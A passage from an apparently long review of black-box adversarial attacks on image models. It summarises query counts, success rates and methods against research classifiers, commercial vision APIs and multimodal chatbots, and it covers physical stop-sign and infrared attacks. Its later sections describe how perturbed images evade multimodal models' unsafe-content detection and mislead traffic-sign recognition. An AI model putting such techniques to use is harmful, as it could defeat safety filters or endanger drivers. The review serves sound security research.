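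The attacks so far change pixels directly. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search among the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. If *z*₀ is the code of the original *x*, *z* is the altered code, and *G* is the part of the network that rebuilds pictures, the adversarial example is

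*x* + *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₀)

Adding only the difference keeps the original's fine detail, which the autoencoder would otherwise blur. After 5,000 queries, the altered picture's similarity to the original was above 0.99 on a standard scale where 1 means identical.

The researchers say that using differences doubles the number of dimensions available to the search, but their proof shows only that the number can't more than double. The attacker also needs a trained autoencoder, although one trained on ImageNet worked for pictures of places and faces too.

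### Why targeted attacks cost more

After 5,000 queries, the median targeted example from HopSkipJumpAttack was still at a distance of 38.79 from the original image, about 17 times as far as the median untargeted example. That distance is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 25 brightness steps. A targeted attack is harder partly because it must reach one particular class, but Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also blamed the starting point. The attack starts from an arbitrary image of that class, and the search may get stuck at a poor solution.

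The first difficulty in ray search is finding a ray that reaches the target class. Yuan and colleagues took photographs and randomly chosen target classes, then pointed a ray from each photograph toward a picture of some other class, raising or lowering every pixel value by the same amount. On ImageNet, only 0.5% of these rays passed through the target class. When the ray pointed toward a picture of the target class, 10.1% did. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of 1,000, the figures were 21.5% and 38.7%.

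Their attack, GuidedRay, therefore makes many variations of the sample picture by rotating it, cropping it, adding noise or changing its colours. It tests the ray toward each variation with a single query. As soon as one ray reaches the wanted class, the attack improves it with the same method as RayS. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 200 varied rays contained at least one that worked in 98% of trials, compared with 73% for a set of 200 very similar rays.

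The number of classes makes a large difference to GuidedRay's success rate. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain pictures of the same size, and the researchers used the same architecture, perturbation limit and budget of 5,000 queries for both. The attack succeeded on 81.0% of pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on 30.4% of those from CIFAR-100, which has 100.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, start from an image of the target class and blend it toward the original, mostly in smooth areas. They avoid changing the edges of objects because classifiers rely on them. Their method needed 251 queries on average to reduce the distance to the original by 60%, compared with 845 for the next best method. But the remaining change can still be easy to see after a 60% reduction. After 400 queries on ResNet-50,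 the median distance was 48.8, or about 32 brightness steps per pixel value. The researchers intend the method as a fast first stage before another attack.

### Attacks on adversarially trained models

Some early defences hid the gradient, which does little against an attacker who never uses it. One of them, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the probabilities of a first, which makes the gradients nearly vanish. On MNIST, this stopped the fast gradient sign method completely, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded with changes only slightly larger than on the undefended network.

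Adversarial training is much more effective because it moves the boundary. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 11.0% of pictures at ε = 0.3, even with 50,000 queries per picture. A standard white-box attack succeeded on only 7.4%, so the low success rate was not a failure of the black-box method.

Chen and Gu tested RayS on five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attack, with ε = 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per picture. The table shows each network's accuracy under RayS and under a 100-step gradient attack with full access to the network.

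| Training method | No attack | White-box attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 46.9% |

Using only the networks' predicted labels, RayS did almost as well as the white-box attack on the first two networks and far better on the other three. Those three had seemed more robust than the first two but turned out to be less robust.

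The likely reason is that a white-box attack follows the loss, which can be a poor guide to how close a picture is to being misclassified. For example, two pictures can have the same probability for the correct class even though, for one of them, a single wrong class is almost as likely. RayS measures the distance to the boundary directly, so this kind of training doesn't distort its results. A black-box attack can therefore reveal weaknesses that a white-box attack misses, even though it uses less information about the model.

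Limiting the attacker to fewer queries gives the defender more protection. With 1,000 queries per picture, the best version of the attack by Liu and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet model 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for RayS. On a similar CIFAR-10 model, the rates were 22.5% and 20.5%. The carefully chosen starting ray that helped so much on ordinary models made little difference on these two.

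Targeted attacks succeed least often. When Yuan and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, GuidedRay's success rate fell from 81.0% to 5.7%. It was also 5.7% on a network trained with TRADES. None of the older attacks they tried exceeded 1.3% on either network.

### Comparing the results

The table lists results on models without special defences. Rows with the same letter come from the same test and can be compared with each other. Rows marked "no" can't be compared with any other row.

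| Attack | Tested by | Dataset and target | Limit (ε) | Query budget | Success rate | Comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Liu and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 20.5% | A |
| TtBA | Liu and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 32.5% | A |
| RayS | Liu and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 89.5% | A |
| ADBA | Liu and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 93.5% | A |
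| Liu and colleagues' attack | Liu and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97.5% | A |
| RayS | Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 98.8% | B |
| ADBA, median version | Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.3% | B |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Chen and Gu | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 19.9% | C |
| RayS | Chen and Gu | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.8% | C |
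| GuidedRay, targeted | Yuan and colleagues | ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 40.2% | no |
| GuidedRay, targeted | Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 5,000 | 81.0% | no |
| Edge-based attack, targeted | Swaminathan and Akgün | ImageNet, four models | none | 251 on average | 60% cut in distance | no |

The table has no row for ARS-OPT or the autoencoder attack. ARS-OPT aims for a small L2 change and the autoencoder attack aims for visual similarity, and neither measure can be converted into a success rate at a fixed ε.

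Ranking methods by query counts from different papers could easily put them in the wrong order. Groups B and C use the same dataset, architecture, limit and budget, but RayS needed 574 queries on average in one test and 1,244 in the other. Wang and colleagues downloaded newer weights for ResNet-50, which probably made their target harder to fool. The basic version of ADBA shows a similar gap, with an average of 769 queries in its own paper and 249 in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

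Small differences within a group may also be due to chance. In group A, each rate comes from 200 pictures, so the gap between 97.5% and 93.5% is eight pictures. In the same tests, HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate fell from 23.0% to 21.0% when the budget rose from 3,000 to 5,000 queries. Extra queries can't undo a success, so this drop must come from random variation between runs.

#### Pictures that resist

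Researchers usually average query counts over successful attacks only, which makes weak attacks look efficient. In Chen and Gu's tests on ResNet-50, the median was 183 queries for HopSkipJumpAttack and 296 for RayS, but HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only a fifth of the pictures, presumably the easiest ones.

A fairer measure is the total number of queries divided by the number of successes. Suppose every failed attempt used the full 10,000 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack then spent

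(199 × 750 + 801 × 10,000) / 199 ≈ 41,000 queries

for each picture on which it succeeded. For RayS, with 998 successes at 574 queries each and two failures, the figure is about 594.

Even when an attack nearly always succeeds, its average query count can hide wide variation between pictures. Liu and colleagues attacked a large CLIP model, a type of network trained on pictures and captions, with up to 40,000 queries per picture. Every attack succeeded, with a median of 103 queries and an average of 1,555, so a minority of pictures must have taken many thousands each. An attacker who can use any picture of a stop sign would choose an easy one, but one who has to alter a particular picture may need the full budget. A long search is also easier to notice because its queries closely resemble one another.

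Some measures do include failures. Chen and Gu report the average distance to the boundary over all pictures, whether or not the attack got within the limit. Yuan and colleagues report the average success rate over the range from 0 to 5,000 queries. On ImageNet, this was 30.8% for GuidedRay and 23.8% for the next best attack.

#### Older attacks as baselines

A new attack usually looks good because its inventors compare it with older attacks that they run themselves, and they may not run them as well as possible. For example, in HopSkipJumpAttack's original paper, the median L-infinity change on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of the images were well within a limit of 0.05. Yet three later teams, using that limit and between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, reported success rates of 12.7% to 21.0% for the attack.

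The original test used only 100 pictures from ten classes, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Different settings or software are more plausible explanations, especially as the later results barely improve with more queries. The results don't conflict on CIFAR-10, where Chen and Gu measured 99.7% for HopSkipJumpAttack. RayS may well be the better method on ImageNet, but its lead is probably smaller than the table shows.

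Suya and colleagues found a similar problem in their review. One query attack had lost to a newer method in that method's own paper, but it won when they gave it a substitute model. They argued that a comparison is fair only if both attackers start with the same knowledge and resources. By that standard, PARS-OPT, which uses a substitute model, and the autoencoder attack belong in a different category from RayS. Yuan and colleagues left attacks with pretrained substitutes out of their comparison for this reason. Leaving them out makes the test fair, but it doesn't show whether an attacker who could download a substitute would do better with one of those attacks.

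Suya and colleagues also recommended counting the attacker's computing time. Query counts omit this time, which can be long even for an attack that uses few queries. Some attacks reached notably higher success rates when the researchers compared them by running time, so the best choice depends on whether the attacker is short of queries or time.

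## Tests on live commercial image services

In most experiments so far, the researchers owned the target model. Researchers have also attacked models they could reach only through a company's interface, so they couldn't tailor the attack to the model's design, even by accident.

### Models that companies trained to order

Papernot and colleagues first tried their substitute attack on MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and waited 36 hours for a model that classified 94.97% of held-out digits correctly. MetaMind's interface then returned only a label for each picture they sent.

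The researchers trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test digits and another from the 100 digits they had drawn on a trackpad. The second took 6,400 queries. Both substitutes were poor classifiers, labeling 81.2% and 67.0% of test digits correctly. But when the researchers used them to alter test digits with ε = 0.3, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered using the first substitute and 78.72% of those altered using the second. At ε = 0.25, the model classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and with larger changes it classified most digits as 4s or 8s.

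The researchers then had Amazon and Google train models on the same kind of data. Both models classified about 92% of ordinary test digits correctly. For each model, the researchers trained two substitutes from 100 seeds, a neural network and a logistic regression. The table shows how often each company's model misclassified the adversarial examples made with these substitutes at ε = 0.3.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
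|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with reversed steps and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

At the commercial price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018, 800 queries would cost about $2. Attacks using a logistic regression substitute fooled Google's model more often after 2,000 queries with the two refinements than after 6,400 without them.

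The researchers also tried to harden Google's model by adding adversarial examples to the training data. This method requires generating new examples during training, which the service didn't allow, so they uploaded large batches instead. The retrained model still got every example wrong after six rounds of the attack.

The researchers knew little about the models they attacked, which makes these tests stronger. They never learned which technique Google used, and they learned Amazon's only from its documentation. But they knew the training data because they had uploaded it, and most of their seeds came from the same collection. Only the digits drawn on a trackpad came from outside it, and they worked nearly as well.

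The task was also very easy for an attacker. The pictures were small greyscale images of digits, and the changes at ε = 0.3 were large. Amazon's model turned out to be a logistic regression, so an error rate of 96% is about what the theory of linear classifiers predicts. This result is weak evidence about the deep networks that companies sell for recognizing photographs.

### Services that the researchers had not trained

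In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked a harder target, Clarifai's image recognition service, with examples that fooled several public ImageNet networks at once. They did not know Clarifai's model, training data or list of labels, and they sent no queries to build a substitute.

In earlier tests, targeted examples made on a single network almost never kept their target label on another network, while many of those made on an ensemble did. Both untargeted and targeted examples then transferred to Clarifai. In the laboratory comparisons of untargeted attacks, a typical pixel value changed by about 23 brightness steps, enough to make a photograph look noisy.

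Brendel and colleagues applied their Boundary Attack to two other Clarifai models, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities. The attack needs only labels, but a full run would be expensive on a service that charges for each query.

Google Cloud Vision was hard to attack because it returned at most ten labels, drawn from several thousand that Google had not published, with scores whose meaning was unclear. Ilyas and colleagues carried out the first targeted attack on it. They started with a picture of the target class and changed it step by step toward the picture they wanted to disguise, while keeping the target label among those returned. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that their one published example took about 20,000 queries, or about $48 at the price they quoted. The change was as large as 25.5 brightness steps.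 A single example shows that the attack is possible, but it can't show how often the attack would work.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) also tested Google Cloud Vision, using an attack that takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The attack adds a small random pattern to the image or subtracts it, and keeps the change if it lowers the correct label's score.

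Later tests on Google's service mostly used transfer, and the three described here all used ResNet-50 as the substitute. *StyLess* (2023) changed the service's top label on 85.2% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 75.6% for an older attack. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports a targeted attack that succeeded on 342 of 500 photographs, compared with 232 for the older attack. In *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022), the success rate ranged from 23% when the target class was "parachute" to 61% when it was "bulldog".

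The two targeted tests used a generous definition of success. An attack succeeded if the target label, or a similar one, appeared among the ten labels the service returned. For "bulldog", the researchers accepted "dog", which partly explains why that class had the highest success rate.

### When a service returns many labels

The untargeted result has the opposite problem. In one example, Amazon's Rekognition service gave a photograph of a baseball three correct labels: "sports" (91.7%), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). If a slight change to the image put "sphere" first, a test based only on the top label would count the attack as a success, even though the service had made no mistake.

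This example comes from *Transfer Attacks Revisited* by Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), who tried to count only real errors. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they reviewed the labels the services gave to unaltered photographs and listed all those a reasonable person would accept. They also ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon, and below 10% for the Chinese services Baidu and Aliyun, which tend to give lower scores. They counted an altered picture as misclassified only if no acceptable label remained.

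The researchers altered each of 200 photographs in 180 ways, using different combinations of substitute, training method and attack. Sending all 36,000 pictures to one service would have cost about $86 at the 2018 price. The first two columns of figures are averages over the attacks made with ResNet substitutes, and the last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | No acceptable label left | Substitute's wrong label returned | No acceptable label left, random noise |
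|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the services, since the thresholds and lists of acceptable labels differ. In a second task, telling male from female faces, error rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7% across the three services that offered it.

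For the noise test, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the substitute. They never calculated a gradient, yet the noise was more effective than the average attack on all four services. This is partly because the noise changed every value by the full amount allowed, while the average includes attacks designed to make the smallest possible change. Across all the attacks, the error rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the L2 size of the change. A change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, and the researchers acknowledge that people could see some of it. At that size, a success may show only that the service misclassifies noisy images.

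Some of the errors probably had nothing to do with an attack. In the study's regression, the error rate on Google is about 19% for the three methods that change pictures least and about 31% for the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Changes as small as those three methods make rarely transfer to other models, so Google's service probably gave many of these photographs no acceptable label, or one with too little confidence, before they were altered.

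The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of substitute. Attacks that took one large step did better than those that took many small ones, as they had in the laboratory benchmark. Pretraining the substitute changed the error rate by only about 2 percentage points, and the depth of a ResNet substitute made no clear difference. Among the VGG networks, an older convolutional family, the 16-layer version beat both shallower and deeper ones by about 8 points, which an attacker would have had little chance of predicting.

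The gap between 23% here and 85% in *StyLess* therefore probably has several causes. The *StyLess* attack was newer and its creators had tuned it for transfer, whereas Mao and colleagues averaged over good and bad attacks and trained their substitutes for only ten classes. They also used a much stricter test of success, and nobody has measured how much of the gap that explains.

### Models that answer in sentences

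Companies now also sell multimodal models, which take a picture and a question and reply in ordinary text, so the attacker has no list of labels to aim for. The usual approach relies on public CLIP networks, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when the two match. The attacker picks a target picture and alters another picture until the CLIP networks give it numbers close to the target's. The attack works if the commercial model, when given the altered picture, describes the target.

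Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this kind, on 24 models, in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. Their attack matches several of the later layers of the CLIP networks as well as the final output, which was all that earlier attacks matched. It also randomly switches off parts of the networks at each step so that the change to the picture does not depend on the peculiarities of any one network. The attack took about four minutes per picture on a single consumer graphics card and sent no queries to the commercial models until the picture was finished.

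To decide whether an attack succeeded, they followed a procedure that is now common:

1. Ask the commercial model to describe the altered picture.
2. Ask it to describe the target picture.
3. Have a language model rate how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1.
4. Count a success if the rating is above 0.5.

With changes of up to 16 brightness steps, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading commercial models. The table shows results on five of them for both this attack and M-Attack, a 2025 method that used the same three CLIP networks.

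| Model | M-Attack, 16 steps | New attack, 8 steps | New attack, 12 steps | New attack, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 59% | 71% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 25% | 67% | 79.7% |

These results are more convincing than the earlier ones on Google Cloud Vision, because random noise might make a model misdescribe a picture but is unlikely to make it describe a specific different picture. Two older attacks with the same limit of 16 steps averaged only 2.1% and 0.6%, so the language model doing the rating rarely found a match by chance.

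An attack can count as a success even if traces of the original remain. The rating instructions allow a score of 0.5 to 0.7 when two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or detail. In one example, the researchers altered a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble a scene of geese on water. Several models described geese or ducks beside a brightly coloured dock, and Gemini described the picture as a surreal composite.

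#### How much depends on the judge

The threshold for success can change the result a great deal. *DarkLLM* (2026) also reports results for M-Attack, including an average similarity of 0.31 and a success rate of 65.0% on GPT-4o. Nie and colleagues measured almost the same average similarity for M-Attack on GPT-5.4, 0.325, but a success rate of only 29.1%. *DarkLLM* must have used a lower threshold, because it reports a success rate of 42.0% for M-Attack on Gemini 3 Flash with an average similarity of 0.17. If 42% of the answers had scored above 0.5, the average would have been at least 0.21.

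Other researchers compare the model's caption with the picture itself instead of comparing two descriptions. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses a CLIP network to measure how well the caption fits the picture, and counts the attack as a success if the fit is poor. By that measure, its attack succeeded 67.7% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o. Any wrong or vague caption can fit poorly, so this test is untargeted. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports both a model's verdict and the CLIP score, since a picture has no single correct caption.

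A simpler solution is to ask a question whose answer is easy to check. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) sent altered pictures and captions to four small OpenAI models and asked whether each pair matched. One established attack succeeded about 69% of the time on both GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, but 32.9% of the time on GPT-5 nano and 47.4% on GPT-5 mini.

Nie and colleagues also asked six commercial models questions with known answers. The share of replies that exactly matched the reference answer fell from 50.3% on the original pictures to 12.1% on the altered ones. In another test, they asked models whether a picture contained a given kind of unsafe content, such as violence. The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Because these figures do not depend on a language model's similarity ratings,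 they suggest that lenient judging does not fully explain the high success rates on descriptions.

#### Which versions the researchers tested

Knowing which company made a model helps little in predicting how well it resists attack. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found Claude 4.5 the most robust of four models in March. The paper's attack succeeded on GPT-4o 81% or 74% of the time, depending on the criterion. Six months later, Nie and colleagues fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more often than GPT-5.4. Both the attacks and the models differed, so these results don't show that either company's models became weaker or stronger.

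Some of the versions tested were also the smaller, cheaper ones. In Nie and colleagues' results, "Gemini 3.1" is Flash-Lite, and most of the Claude results are for Sonnet rather than the larger Opus. It is unclear which version of Grok was tested, because the main results give a success rate of 85.7% on Grok 4.3, but the list of models tested has Grok 4.1 Fast. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. The attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with a high level of reasoning.

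## Physical tests with traffic signs and research models

In every attack described so far, the target received the altered picture as a file. When Papernot and colleagues attacked their traffic sign classifier, for example, it received all 3,072 pixel values exactly as they had set them. Someone who wants to fool a passing car can change only the sign, because the car's camera takes the picture.

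An attacker who alters a physical sign loses most of the control that digital attacks depend on. A sign 40 feet (12 metres) away covers about one sixty-fourth as many pixels as it does from 5 feet, so each pixel of the distant view blends what 64 pixels recorded separately up close. A pattern that brightens some points and darkens their neighbours mostly averages out. The viewing angle can make the sign look narrower, light and shade shift its colours, motion blurs it, and a printer can reproduce only some of the colours that a computer can calculate. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add two more limits. The attacker can't alter the background behind the sign, and a change of a few brightness steps may be too faint for the camera to record. They therefore used changes that a driver would see but probably ignore,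 such as marks that look like graffiti, instead of invisible ones.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed a general method for making changes that survive the camera, called expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates many ways in which the camera might see the object and looks for one change that works well on average. Written as a formula, the attacker chooses the altered picture *x*′ that maximizes

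E[ log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) ] − λ · E[ *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

Here *t* is a random transformation, such as turning the picture by 20 degrees and darkening it, and E is the average over the transformations the attacker wants to allow for. *P* is the probability the model gives the target class *y*. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original *x* after both undergo the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

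Suppose the attacker considers three views of a stop sign: from the front, from the side and in dim light. One change to the sign gives "yield sign" a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.05 in the other two views. Another gives it a probability of 0.6 in all three. An attacker optimizing for the front view alone would choose the first change. An attacker using expectation over transformation would choose the second, because the logarithm of its probability averages −0.5 across the three views, compared with −2.0 for the first.

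The attacker can't calculate the average over every possible view, so at each step the method draws a few new transformations at random and averages their gradients. The random resizing and shuffling that help examples transfer between models work in much the same way.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method with full access to an ImageNet classifier. They altered 1,000 photographs and put each through 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, noise and changes in brightness. The classifier returned the target class 96.4% of the time on average. Under the same transformations, it classified the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time and returned the target class for them only 0.01% of the time, so ordinary errors can't explain the result.

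They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints. The classifier labeled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and the baseball "espresso" in 59%. The method's drawback is that a change generally has to be larger to fool the classifier across a wider range of views.

### The dispute over stop signs

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial examples threatened self-driving cars. Lu and co-authors found that examples made with standard methods stopped working when the viewpoint changed, and that standard detectors still found stop signs that had been physically altered to fool them. Eykholt and colleagues reported that altered stop signs did fool classifiers, even as the viewpoint changed.

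Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers and had full access to them. LISA-CNN recognized 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN recognized German signs, plus the American stop sign, with 95.7% accuracy. The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They then filmed signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles (32 kilometres) per hour and tested every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier labelled the altered sign as the chosen speed limit and had correctly classified an unaltered stop sign under the same conditions.

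| Altered stop sign | Classifier | 15 fixed positions | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size printed poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

A car that used one of these classifiers and took a majority vote over the frames would have classified the sign as a speed limit in all three moving tests. But 15 positions is a small sample, in which the difference between 100% and 80% is only three photographs.

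Both sides could be right, because they tested different kinds of system. Eykholt and colleagues said detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and they cropped every picture by hand to match the pictures they had used to design the attack. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and may draw the box around it slightly differently in each frame.

The same paper includes a partial test of how much the cropping mattered. When the researchers cropped the pictures of the abstract stickers at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the targeted success rate fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label to 90% of the pictures, and GTSRB-CNN to all of them. Imprecise cropping therefore weakens the attack, but not nearly enough to explain a complete failure against detectors.

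Another part of the explanation is that using a sign designed for one model against another is a transfer attack, and targeted attacks often fail to transfer even between two classifiers. If such a sign fails to fool a detector, that does not show that detectors are harder to fool with signs designed for them.

In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues next designed stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLO, a widely used detector. In their video, YOLO missed the sign in almost every frame and detected it only from about 3 to 4 feet away. The stickers also worked on another detector, Faster R-CNN, but less well. The researchers had to simulate a wider range of conditions than for a classifier, probably because a detector also uses the sign's surroundings. They published no success rates, so the demonstration shows that hiding a sign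 from a detector was possible, but not how reliably it worked.

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that several studies found that signs like those of Eykholt and colleagues were not dangerous at the time to detectors, which are more common in autonomous vehicles than classifiers. Lu and co-authors were therefore right about signs made to fool classifiers, but the YOLO stickers show that signs designed for detectors can fool them. The difference between classifiers and detectors explains part of the original disagreement, and poor transfer probably explains the rest.

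### Attackers who can only query

Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the attack would work without access to the model. Expectation over transformation makes such an attack easier because the attacker can count labels across many simulated views and use the count as a rough score. Suppose the target model labels 62 of 100 simulated views of an altered stop sign "speed limit". If a further small change to the sign raises the count to 65, that change probably helped, even though each query returned only a label. Ilyas and colleagues had estimated scores in a similar way, by counting labels on noisy copies of an image.

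Woitschek and Schneider (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, compared attacks with different levels of access to the model on the same task, which was to make it read a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit. Both worked for the car parts supplier ZF, but the target was a public research model with over 99.9% accuracy on the GTSRB test set. They tested each altered sign under 1,000 simulated combinations of angle, size, colour and noise. The model classified 94.2% of unaltered signs correctly under such conditions.

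| What the attacker uses | Read as speed limit 60 | Still read as stop |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 98.2% | 0.4% |
| All scores, 100 trial directions per step | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| All scores, 2,000 trial directions per step | 92.7% | 5.0% |
| Labels only, 2,000 trial directions per step | 90.6% | 7.5% |
| Labels only, substitute like the target | 95.8% | 3.8% |
| Labels only, different substitute, unrelated seed pictures | 94.8% | 4.2% |

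An attacker who saw only labels did almost as well as one with full access, but needed 200,000 queries for each step of the search. Each step tries 2,000 directions, each direction needs two estimates of the score, and each estimate in the label-only row takes 50 queries. With five queries per estimate, the attack used 20,000 queries per step and still succeeded 84.3% of the time.

The substitutes transferred far better than most targeted attacks in earlier sections, probably because the attacker could change the whole picture by any amount in these tests. The figures all come from simulated views, so they measure whether a change survives the same kinds of transformations the researchers used to design it.

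#### GRAPHITE

Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, photographed real signs. They describe their attack as the first physical one that needs only the classifier's labels. It limits the change to a small part of the sign, then adjusts that part to fool the classifier in as many simulated views as possible.

Existing label-only attacks were a poor starting point. The researchers adapted OPT, the ray search of Cheng and colleagues, and ran it on 90 pairs of signs. It always found a digital adversarial example, using about 920,000 queries on average, but the examples worked in only 1.5% of simulated views, which would make them almost useless on a road. When the researchers required success in 80% of the views, OPT usually reached that level, but it needed about 2 million queries and changed 59% of the picture.

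GRAPHITE did much better. It attacked a 97.7%-accurate version of the German sign classifier from Eykholt and colleagues' study. The researchers tried to make each of the 43 kinds of sign read as every other kind, for a total of 1,806 pairs. On average, an attack changed 16.6% of the picture, took 126,000 queries, and produced the wanted label in 77.8% of simulated views. Results varied widely between pairs. Triangular signs were often hard to disguise, and making a yield sign read as a stop sign never worked.

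Feng and colleagues altered a full-size stop sign in two ways, one meant to make a classifier label it a 30 km/h speed limit sign and the other a pedestrian sign. They photographed each version five times from each of 14 positions in each of three kinds of lighting. The speed limit attack succeeded in 201 of 210 photographs and the pedestrian attack in 198 of 210. In videos taken from a car on a private lot, the speed limit attack succeeded in 39 of 40 frames and the pedestrian attack in 32 of 39.

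These are strong results for two altered signs, but the 420 photographs are not independent trials, because the five taken from each position are nearly identical and both attacks started from the same stop sign. The 1,806 simulated attacks are a better measure of how much success depends on the choice of signs.

The test is also relevant to the 2017 dispute. Feng and colleagues cropped the photographs with a standard YOLO detector, which had learned to find stop signs among other objects. The detector had to find the altered signs before the classifier could misclassify them, and it apparently did, except in some distant video frames that the researchers cropped by hand. The attack therefore fooled the classifier while a separate detector, which it was not designed to fool, still found the stop sign.

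The attacker in this experiment sent image files straight to the classifier and printed only the finished design, which kept queries fast and inexpensive. At the price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018, 126,000 queries would cost about $300. Showing the same images to a car's camera at one per second would take 35 hours. An attacker can use far fewer queries by accepting a less reliable result. With an average of 572 queries, the altered signs worked in 19.9% of simulated views, and 1,665 of the 1,806 pairs worked in at least some views.

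### Signs lit with infrared light

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected a pattern of infrared light onto a traffic sign. Unlike stickers, which stay on a sign in plain view, this light is invisible to people, but cameras without an infrared filter record it. The attacker rearranges the pattern at random and keeps each new arrangement that brings the classifier's scores closer to the wanted result.

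The researchers first tested the attack on digital pictures with simulated infrared light. Their classifiers were a small network trained on GTSRB, with 98.8% accuracy, and LISA-CNN, with 99.6%. In dim light, the untargeted attack succeeded on 95.1% of GTSRB pictures with an average of 68 queries. Getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit was harder. That attack succeeded 76.4% of the time and took 376 queries.

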